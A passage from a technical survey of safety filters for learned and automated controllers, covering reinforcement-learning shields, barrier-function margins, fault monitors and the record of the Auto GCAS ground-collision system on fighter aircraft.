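A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. In cell 2, the list contains "stay" and "back". A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. If the robot chooses "forward" in cell 2, for example, the shield might replace it with "stay". Alshiekh and colleagues called these arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding.

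A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to a list of safe actions, whereas a post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training. With a post-shield, however, someone has to decide which action replaces an unsafe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes several options: a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent values most highly. The last option disturbs the agent's policy least. Alshiekh and colleagues get a similar effect by having the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

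### Effects on training

With a post-shield, the agent may propose one action and see the result of another. It can learn about the executed action from the reward, but the designer must decide what it learns about the rejected one. The designer can penalise the rejected action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without carrying it out, or give it the same reward as its replacement. In the second case, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the rejected action, so its final policy may include unsafe actions that the shield has to replace every time.

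Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, since even penalties do not guarantee a safe policy, but they did not test removing it. In the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, only the networks trained with penalties learned to stop proposing unrecoverable commands, which suggests that penalizing such commands matters a great deal. Removing a pre-shield is probably risky too, because the agent has never tried the blocked actions and so has not learned from experience to avoid them.

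In the original experiments, shielded agents never broke the safety rules and usually learned faster. A simulated car that had to drive around a block without hitting the walls was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but it never crashed and learned faster with one. In the water tank, agents with and without shields both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations but didn't affect the score. The shields for the car, the tank and two grid worlds each took at most two seconds to compute.

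Corrections can speed up learning because the agent updates its estimates for both the rejected and the executed action at once. If it ranks three actions, it can update up to four estimates. But penalizing the agent for rejected actions can make the final policy worse. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent that found the best route ranked three actions and received no penalties.

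A learning algorithm can still converge to an optimal policy when a shield filters its actions, provided that the agent can observe any internal state the shield has and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions does not change over time. Under these conditions, the environment and the shield together form a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. Any algorithm that converges on such models therefore converges with the shield in place.

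Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid environments for which their software automatically generates the shield's model. In one environment, the agent had to reach a goal without letting an opponent catch it. The opponent followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield allowed for any move it might make. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low throughout training. This is probably because the shielded agent only had to learn the route to the goal, while the unshielded agent also had to learn how to avoid being caught.

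### Tolerating some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that has any chance of leading to disaster. In highly random environments, this can rule out nearly every action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of an agent's choices that such a shield allowed in four environments, with three agents in each. The share ranged from 99% for a cautious agent in a drone-delivery task to 2% in a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. In that grid, the agent would have had only a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit without a shield.

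The corridor has the same problem. If the robot has to collect a parcel from cell 3, the shield prevents it from ever doing so. Suppose a robot that backs away in a wet cell slides forward 10% of the time. Let p3 and p4 be the lowest achievable probabilities of eventually falling down the stairs from cells 3 and 4. If the robot always backs away, and stays in cell 2 once it gets there, then

p3 = 0.1·p4 and p4 = 0.1 + 0.9·p3.

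The solution is p3 ≈ 1.1% and p4 ≈ 11%. A robot that enters cell 3 once and then acts as safely as possible has about a 1 in 91 chance of falling, which its owner might accept.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced the *δ-shield* to allow such risks. The risk of an action is the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

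δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in that state),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions are allowed, and with δ = 0 nothing is blocked. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. In cell 3, going forward is ten times as risky as going back, so the shield blocks it unless δ is 0.1 or less.

This definition doesn't help the robot in cell 2. Staying there carries no risk, so the right-hand side is zero, and the shield blocks the move to cell 3 for every δ above zero. Heck and colleagues saw the same effect in all their test environments. A completely safe policy existed in each one, so the δ-shield allowed no more than a classical shield.

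Other versions avoid this by limiting how much an action's risk can exceed the lowest risk, or by setting a fixed limit on the risk of each action. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit and also call it δ, but in their version a *smaller* δ is stricter. With a limit of 2%, the robot may enter cell 3 but not go on to cell 4. If it slides into cell 4 anyway, no action meets the limit, and the shield allows only the least risky one, going back.

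Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Every trip into cell 3 satisfies the 2% limit, but after 100 trips the probability that the robot has fallen down the stairs is about 67%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. In a power-management task, Heck and colleagues wanted to keep the probability of reaching a bad state below 1%. A shield that limited the difference in risk allowed every choice a greedy agent made, and the agent reached a bad state with a probability of 47.9%. To enforce a limit on the whole run, a shield generally has to take the agent's earlier choices into account.

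Even without such a guarantee, δ-shields can help a lot during training. Jansen and colleagues tested them on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes, and the shield looked ten steps ahead. The results cover 300 training games in each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
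|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped less in the larger mazes because several ghosts can surround the player, and ten steps of lookahead are not enough to prevent this. It still raised the average score in the largest maze from -129 to 340. In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to avoid other vehicles, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

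These shields could be computed only because safety depends on the positions of the player and ghosts, not on which dots are left. For the classic Pac-Man maze, leaving out the dots reduced the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12. The researchers also analysed each ghost separately and ignored those too far away to matter within ten steps. The shield for the largest maze still took about five and a half hours to compute on one processor core.

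Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with fixed risk limits of 1% and 0.1% in a MiniGridSafe environment with slippery tiles beside lava. The shields made the agent keep its distance from the lava. With either limit, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training, so a good average reward did not show that it had become safe.

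### Shields for uncertain models

All these risk calculations require probabilities, which engineers often have to estimate from data. If the robot slides in 10 of 100 trials in the corridor, the best single estimate of the chance of sliding is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%. The risk of entering cell 3 could be anywhere from about 0.25% to 3.6%. A *robust* shield uses the worst value in the interval, so with a limit of 2% it blocks the move. An *optimistic* shield uses the best value and allows it. If the robot slides in 1,000 of 10,000 trials, the worst-case risk falls to about 1.2%, and the robust shield allows the move too.

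*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee based on this idea. Its shield treats the unknown probabilities as if an opponent could choose any values for them within the intervals. It also tracks how much of the permitted risk remains, so the limit applies to the whole run. The paper includes a proof that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit. In the experiments, the intervals were wide enough to contain the true probabilities with at least 95% confidence.

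No amount of sampling can show that an event never happens. The method therefore requires advance knowledge of either which transitions are possible or how small the probability of a possible transition can be.

The researchers compared their robust shields with ones built on single best estimates, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the shields built on best estimates often missed the required level of safety. The robust shields met it but earned lower rewards, and in one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were too small to build a robust shield. With more data, the robust shields earned almost as much reward as a shield that used the true probabilities. Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof.

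Those samples came from a simulator, whereas an *adaptive* shield learns from the agent's own training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Its software counts how often each transition happens and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if the estimated worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

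A cautious shield blocks untried actions as well as those known to be dangerous, which can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that the shield is too cautious. The researchers therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. This helps the shield improve, but the shield does not fully protect the agent during training.

In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without crashing into it, the final policy of unshielded agents crashed in 99.2% of episodes. Adaptive shields reduced this to 3.9%, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the crash rate was similar, at 4.5%, but the average reward was 19.86, so much of the reward was lost because the probabilities were unknown. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the final policy was unsafe in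 8.3% of episodes despite the 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it on that route because less explored routes seemed riskier.

Updating the shield more often did not always help. In a task where the agent had to get past a predator, updating the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7% and lowered the average reward from 5.27 to -10.74. Each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

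The length of the lookahead mattered even more. In one task, the agent chose at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then had to follow its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield, while with 100 steps none were. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 100 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 4.0%, but the average reward also fell, from 24.61 to 8.27.

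## What has to be true for the guarantee to hold?

A shield can fail if its model leaves out something the environment can do, and the other safety filters can fail for similar reasons. Their proofs assume that the model matches the machine, that the state estimate is accurate and that checks happen on time. They also assume that the fallback still works, that the system starts in the safe set and that the constraints cover the harms that matter. If any of these assumptions is false, the proof is still correct but doesn't apply to the machine.

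### Errors in the model

Suppose the car's brakes have worn, so that full braking slows it at a rate of 0.8 instead of 1. The filter still uses h(x) = -2·x1 - x2², which is based on a braking rate of 1. It therefore accepts the state (-2, 2) and commands full braking there. Stopping from speed 2 now takes 2²/(2 × 0.8) = 2.5 units of distance. The wall is only 2 units away, so the car hits it at a speed of about 0.89.

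The usual remedy is a robust margin. If the designer is sure that the brakes will always deliver at least 0.8, the barrier for the moving car can use that figure:

h(x) = -2·x1 - 1.25·x2².

As long as braking strength is at least 0.8, full braking keeps this function from falling. But the safe set is smaller. Two units from the wall, the highest permitted speed drops from 2 to about 1.79, even when the brakes are in perfect condition.

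Designers can also leave h unchanged and add a margin c to the barrier condition, so that the predicted value of h must exceed the usual minimum by c. The margin must be large enough to cover the model's errors, but if it is too large, the machine becomes slow or the filter has no permitted commands left. Choosing c is difficult because the size of the error is usually unknown. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues, for example, strayed 11 metres from its path because of effects missing from its model.

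The error can also change over time. An adaptive controller adjusts its settings as it runs to suit the machine's true dynamics, so a filter may fail while the controller is still learning. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) apply the filter to a reference model, an idealised machine with known equations, and have the adaptive controller make the real machine follow it. The filter's margin shrinks as the controller learns and the gap between the two narrows. The proof requires known upper bounds on the unknown parameters. Part of the margin comes directly from those bounds and does not shrink, so loose bounds keep the filter conservative. The researchers simulated a quadrotor, whose dynamics and actuators differed from the model, flying around an obstacle. Standard filters without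 such a margin failed to guarantee safety.

### Estimating the margin during operation

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) describes a method for finding a suitable margin from data while the machine is running. The method starts with a margin that engineers already know to be large enough, then searches for a smaller one. After each step, the software calculates the *barrier loss*, the amount by which h fell below the model's prediction. If the car with worn brakes applies them fully from (-2, 2) for 0.1 units of time, the model predicts that h will stay at 0, but it falls to about -0.078. The barrier loss is therefore about 0.078, and any margin at least that large would have covered it.

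The software tests several candidate margins at once and keeps an evidence score for each, which statisticians call an *e-value*. Each score starts at 1. In the paper's example, the score rises by 5% after each step in which the loss stays within the candidate margin and falls by 45% after each step in which it does not. If the loss has at least a 10% chance of exceeding the margin at every step, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The software can therefore check the score after every step without weakening the result, and certify the margin as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps.

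A certificate only describes the past, and the robot may since have moved somewhere the model is less accurate. The method therefore also needs a bound on how much the risk of breaking the barrier condition can increase as the state, the command and the disturbances change. It then guarantees, with a confidence the designer chooses, that the probability of breaking the condition at the next step does not exceed a chosen limit.

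Trakas and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a maze, with 200 runs for each filter and a risk limit of 30% per step. The results below are for a confidence of 80%.

| Margin | Average time to finish | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Certified during operation (best version) | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Full margin throughout | 54.4 s | 0% |

The method recovered about half of the time lost to the full margin. Breaking the barrier condition means h fell faster than the filter allows, which does not necessarily cause a collision. The risk stayed within the 30% limit in every run. However, the simplest version, which used cruder bounds on how much the risk could increase, saved no time.

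The guarantee for a whole run is much weaker. Trakas and colleagues prove that the probability of leaving the safe set is at most δ + 1 - (1 - α)^k, where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong certificate, α is the risk limit per step, and k is the number of steps since a certificate first became possible. With δ = 20% and α = 30%, this bound reaches 100% after five steps, so it is useless for a trip through the maze. Even with α = 0.1%, the bound exceeds 63% after 1,000 steps.

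### Errors in the estimated state

A filter uses an estimate of the state, which may be wrong. Suppose the car's sensors can be off by 0.1 in both position and speed. The estimate (-2, 1.9) gives h = 0.39, which looks safe, but the true state could be (-1.9, 2), where h = -0.2 and a crash is inevitable. If the error has a firm bound, the filter can use the worst state consistent with the measurement. A neural network that estimates the state from camera images usually has no such bound.

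In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. A method called *conformal prediction* uses labelled examples that the network did not train on to calculate how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it would allow that action in every state in the set.

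In the corridor example, a robot might mistake cell 2 for cell 1 and move forward onto the wet floor. If the network outputs both cells, the shield allows only "stay", because it permits no other action in both. The robot is safe but can't move until it gets a clearer image. If the network outputs cells 2 and 3, the shield allows no action, because none is safe in cell 3. Scarbro and colleagues call this being *stuck* and leave the response, such as stopping or alerting a human, to the designer.

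One test of the method used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. The network sorted camera images into 15 combinations of position and heading, and a model checker calculated the chances of success and failure from the network's error rates. Raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to fail by leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but more likely to get stuck. The robot was more likely to complete its run at 95% coverage than with an ordinary shield that used a single estimate, but less likely at higher coverage.

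Scarbro and colleagues' main theorem applies only to perfect perception. If each allowed action has a risk of at most λ, and the agent starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 - (1 - λ)^n. With λ = 10%, the bound is about 96% after 30 steps. For imperfect perception, they did not prove a guarantee for single actions or whole runs. The 95% figure holds for images like those used for calibration, but the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore which images it encounters. They suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield on and repeating the process, but have not yet investigated whether this would provide the missing guarantee.

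Sensors also have a limited range, but standard barrier filters assume that the value and slope of h are known everywhere. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) phases the constraint in gradually as the system comes within range of a hazard, and proves that the system still stays in the safe set. Its model puts no limit on command strength, so the system can always turn or brake hard enough. A car with limited brakes also has to limit its speed. If its sensors reach two units ahead, it can't safely exceed speed 2 even on a road that looks empty, because a wall may be just out of range.

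### Late checks

A delay in the data has much the same effect as a longer interval between checks, because the filter evaluates a state that the car has already left. If checks are 0.1 units of time apart and the sensor data are 0.1 units old, the car could accelerate for 0.2 units before the filter can respond. At speed 1, this raises the switching margin from 0.42 to 0.88. The software can undo part of this increase by predicting the car's present state from the commands it has already sent.

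Delays are a particular problem for large robot-control models that plan many actions at once. *Physical AI* gives the example of a model that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a plan and then issues an action every 20 milliseconds. The first action relies on an observation that is 100 milliseconds old, and the second on one that is 120 milliseconds old. The robot receives 50 commands a second but responds to changes in its surroundings less often. The model π0 can execute 25 actions at this rate before it replans. With the same computing delay, the last action would rely on an observation 580 milliseconds old.

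One remedy for outdated actions is to give each batch an expiry time. The software then blocks expired actions unless it has rechecked them, and a fallback controller takes over in the meantime. The filter can also run faster than the model, but this helps only if it uses newer measurements, because a stale estimate shared by the two can cause errors in both.

### Faults in the machine

Engineers compute the recovery region for a machine with no faults. After a physical fault, that region may contain states from which the fallback can no longer recover, so the decision module may switch to it too late.

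*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the Simplex architecture to deal with this by adding an uncertainty monitor. The monitor compares the machine's actual motion with the motion the model predicts from the commands it received. After smoothing, the difference is an estimate of the disturbance acting on the machine. Bad commands from the primary controller do not distort this estimate, because the prediction already accounts for them. The fallback takes over if the estimated disturbance is larger than a healthy machine could produce, or if the state is about to leave the recovery region.

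In one version, the fallback subtracts the estimated disturbance from its own command, which cancels much of the fault's effect. Wang and colleagues prove that the machine then stays within a fixed distance, ε, of the path an undisturbed ideal machine would follow. They take an ellipsoid that the ideal machine never leaves and shrink it by at least ε on every side. The resulting recovery region is valid both before and after the fault. Allowing for more severe faults makes ε larger and the region smaller, possibly until none is left.

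Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft with a fault that roughly tripled the disturbance. The monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs.

The proof assumes that the disturbance stays within known bounds, that faults do not follow each other too quickly, and that no sensor or actuator fails. Because of the last condition, it does not cover the car's worn brakes. A fallback that is already braking as hard as it can cannot compensate for the wear. This kind of monitor also can't detect weak brakes until the car uses them, which may be too late. Testing the brakes before each trip would be a better way to find this fault.

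The systems that supply the filter with information can fail too. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a navigation failure must not cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. They suggest checking for implausible data and for missing "heartbeats", regular signals showing that a component is still running. The requirements for Auto GCAS prohibit automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed. This is reasonable when a pilot can take over, but a machine without an operator needs another fallback that does not rely on the failed part.

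### Starting outside the safe set

Software can check that h is at least zero before it lets the primary controller take over. A safe set that changes while the machine is running is harder to handle. If a pedestrian steps out one unit ahead of a car travelling at speed 2, the car's state relative to the pedestrian is (-1, 2), and no controller can stop it in time. Each new obstacle counts as a new start in the proof, so h must again be at least zero when the obstacle appears. To keep the guarantee, designers have to assume limits on where obstacles can appear and how fast they can move, and those assumptions can also be wrong.

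Smaili and Berkane prove that their smoother filter brings a system that starts slightly outside the safe set back into it. Like the ordinary barrier condition, the filter works only if strong enough commands are available, and their model again puts no limit on command strength. Their proof doesn't establish how long recovery takes. Recovery is also of little use when leaving the safe set causes permanent damage, as when a car hits a wall.

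### Hazards missing from the specification

The car's filter has only one constraint, which is to avoid hitting the wall in front. If there is a cliff behind the car, the filter will let it reverse over the edge at any speed, because backing away from the wall increases h. A filter offers no protection against harms that its constraints don't cover. A more capable primary controller may make such harms more likely, because it can do more things that the designers did not consider.

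Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for missing hazards. They go through each command and ask what would happen if the controller left it out, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applied it for too long or too short a time. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot reaching for an object whose position it measured earlier. If a person's hand has since entered the workspace, the movement may be dangerous. The survey notes that this analysis cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards. Safety standards help by setting measurable limits for particular uses, such as the force or pressure an industrial robot may exert on a person.

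Some harms are easy to state but hard to detect. A rule against mixing incompatible cleaning products is simple to write in formal logic, and software can prove that a robot's plan obeys it, but the proof doesn't prevent the harm if the robot has misidentified a bottle. RoboGuard checks plans from language models against safety rules before a robot carries them out. In one set of tests, it reduced the success rate of attempts to make the robot act dangerously from 92.3% to 2.3%, but *Physical AI* points out that its protection still depends on complete rules and an accurate description of the scene. Other rules depend on what happened earlier, so a constraint on the present state alone can't express them.

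### Absolute, probabilistic and empirical claims

The adaptive filter and RSimplex come with absolute guarantees, which hold only while disturbances stay within the stated bounds.

The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee depends on what the probability refers to. For Trakas and colleagues, it is the risk at a single step. The 95% in conformal prediction is an average over images, so the network could be wrong much more often in fog. Some learning methods limit the average penalty for accidents across runs. A robot could stay within that limit and still cause a collision in one run out of 100.

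Empirical claims, such as the detection rate for RSimplex, apply to the conditions tested, and the number of trials limits how much they can show. *Physical AI* calculates that 50 independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 5.8%. For large numbers of failure-free trials, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Showing a rate below one failure per billion flight hours this way would therefore take about three billion flight hours without a failure.

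A real machine often relies on all three kinds of claim. The proof for its filter may be absolute but depend on a state estimate with 95% coverage and a braking strength measured in tests. The claim for the whole machine can't be stronger than the evidence for the state estimate and the brakes.

### Small errors and monitoring

A small model error can have a large effect at the edge of the safe set. If the car's brakes are only 1% weaker than the model assumes, a car braking fully from (-2, 2) hits the wall at speed 0.2, a tenth of its original speed. Further inside the set, a much larger error may do no harm. In the earlier example with α = 1, the barrier filter started braking early from (-2, 1) and never needed more than about 0.53 of full braking. If the brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded force, the same filter still keeps the car off the wall, but its commands reach about 0.7 of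 full braking.

Designers can often calculate how much harm a small error can do. Suppose the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ -α·h in its model, but an error makes the true rate lower by up to w. If the system starts in the safe set, h never falls below -w/α, because at that value the filter requires h to rise at a rate of at least w, enough to cancel the error. With w = 0.1 and α = 1, h never falls below -0.1, so the designer can compensate by placing h = 0 slightly inside the true limit.

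This works only if strong enough commands are still available just outside the set. The car's largest safe set doesn't meet this condition because it already requires full braking at the boundary.

Monitoring can reveal some failures while the machine is running. Timing is the easiest assumption to monitor, because timestamps show when data or commands are late. The barrier loss and the RSimplex monitor can reveal errors in the model, but only after the machine has moved in a way that exposes them. Errors in the state estimate are harder to detect because the machine can't compare the estimate with its true state, although it can compare several sensors with each other. An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act and the fallback doesn't depend on the part that failed.

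No monitor can check directly whether the specification is complete. As *Physical AI* points out, a robot that picks up the wrong cup may not trigger any system-health alarm, because all its components are working normally. People have to find such gaps by studying accidents and near misses, and add the missing constraints.

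## How have safety envelopes performed in aircraft?

The best-documented safety filter in service is Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on American fighter aircraft. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed it to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in September 2014. The primary controller here is a human pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

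### How Auto GCAS works

Auto GCAS locates the aircraft using GPS and other navigation data, and stores a digital terrain map. It predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with the map, so it checks its fallback by simulation, like the filters that use an implicit safe set. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the manoeuvre as a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up (five times the force of gravity). The software starts the manoeuvre at the last moment and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path, so the switching is unlatched in Simplex terms. The pilot can also override the system.

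The height at which the system must act depends on the speed and steepness of the dive. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle γ and speed v, then pulls up at n g without changing speed. Before it is level, it loses a height of

(v²/g) · ln((n - cos γ)/(n - 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One real recovery allows a rough check of this formula. In March 2021, the system took over an F-22 that was 4,520 feet above the Pacific, pointing 42 degrees nose-down at about 800 miles per hour, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). For a 5 g pull, the formula gives a loss of about 2,660 feet. The recovery ended at 1,730 feet, a loss of 2,790. The F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5 g, and the formula leaves out the roll, but the physics is clearly simple enough to predict well.

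The Aviationist reports that the Air Force originally intended the system to act when an aircraft was within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return. At the rate the F-22 was diving, an aircraft loses nearly 1,200 feet in 1.5 seconds.

### Why preventing collisions is the third priority

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, so the system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second is not to interfere with low flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

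Runtime assurance usually puts safety ahead of non-interference, but an unneeded recovery can be dangerous too. A jet that suddenly pulls up at 5 g in close formation could hit its neighbour, and pulling out of an attack too early makes the mission fail. Pilots who expect false alarms may also override the system and lose its protection. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, test director Tucker Hamilton raised the same concerns, saying that the system should do no harm and cause no "nuisance issues".

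Acting at the last moment keeps false alarms rare, but it leaves less room for errors in the map, the estimated position or the predicted path.

### From the first tests to the May 2016 recovery

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn them into rates. Shapiro reports that when Mapes added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

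AFRL finished its development tests in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.18% with 95% confidence. Planned test dives are probably less varied than real emergencies, so this upper limit is likely too low.

The best-known recovery in service happened over Arizona. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates it to 5 May 2016 and describes the pilot as a trainee from an allied nation. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The F-16 went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times, and cockpit warnings sounded. At about the time of the third call, Auto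 GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Warnings alone could not have saved an unconscious pilot in time, and neither could an earlier device that recovers the aircraft when the pilot presses a button. The student woke during the pull-up and added to it, and the instructor could not tell at first who had flown the recovery. The recording from the head-up display made this clear after the flight.

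Two pilots who passed out over Nevada in 2020 also woke and helped recover their jets, but their actions alone would have come too late, according to the Air Force Safety Center in Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other because the jets' speeds and flight paths differed.

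### How many pilots has it saved?

Published counts differ mainly because they come from different dates:

| Date | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 4 F-16s | 4 | Shapiro |
| July 2021 | 10 F-16s | 11 | AFRL |
| April 2022 | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | not given | The Aviationist |
| December 2026 | 12 F-16s | at least 13 | Lockheed Martin |

The last row comes from NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which reports a speech in which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel will buy the system. The F-16 figure is the same as in April 2022, so either there were no further saves in more than four years or the company has not updated its count.

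Whether an F-22 recovery counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. In December 2016, a disoriented pilot heard the system's warning and pulled up before the system took control. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save, along with the Pacific recovery and one in Alaska in 2020. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaskan case as definite. The Aviationist attributes the disagreement to differences in the available data and in the software versions.

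Even so, by 2021 the system had already saved more than the ten lives the Air Force expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

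The 98% is the developer's estimate, and a count of saves cannot confirm it without a denominator, as Mapes found with the earlier study. The most useful comparison would be between ground collisions per flying hour with and without the system. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, said in 2021 that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the F-16 models that then carried it, but he gave no rates.

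### Crashes and hazards beyond its reach

Many aircraft have flown without Auto GCAS. In 2001 a test pilot and a photographer died when their F-16 flew into the ground, and a later commander of the pilot's squadron said the system could have saved them. By April 2022, the Air Force had it on all its active F-22s and almost all its F-35As, but on only about two-thirds of its F-16s. Older F-16s are harder to equip because they have analogue flight controls. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

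Installing Auto GCAS would not have prevented every crash. On 6 January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without the system disappeared during a night mission. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, the pilot had reported a fault in the mission computer and could no longer see the jet's flight path or determine its altitude. The loss led to calls for faster installation, which Taiwan's air force expects to complete by the end of 2028. But a former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes data from the same computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

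U.S. Air Force investigators (2021) concluded that an F-16 pilot who crashed in Michigan in December 2020 had become disoriented in cloud and flown into the ground. Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this kind of accident, but it relies on GPS, and the pilot had just been dealing with a loss of GPS signal. A fault that confuses the pilot can therefore disable Auto GCAS at the same moment.

Auto GCAS also protects only against collisions with the ground. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. AFRL successfully flight-tested a combined system for both kinds of collision in 2017, but four years later it still could not put the system into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing position and speed.

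The comparison suggests why Auto GCAS has done so well. The ground stays still and engineers can map it in advance, whereas another aircraft moves unpredictably and the filter needs fresh data about it. The physics of a pull-up is also well understood, and one manoeuvre works from a wide range of dives. Engineers can expect similar results from a filter for a learned controller only if the hazard is as narrow and the fallback as reliable.

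### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 it modified for flight-control experiments. In December 2022, machine-learning agents flew it in 12 tests over California. Four teams supplied the agents for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems, but some differences from the simulations. The opponents and weapons in those tests were simulated.

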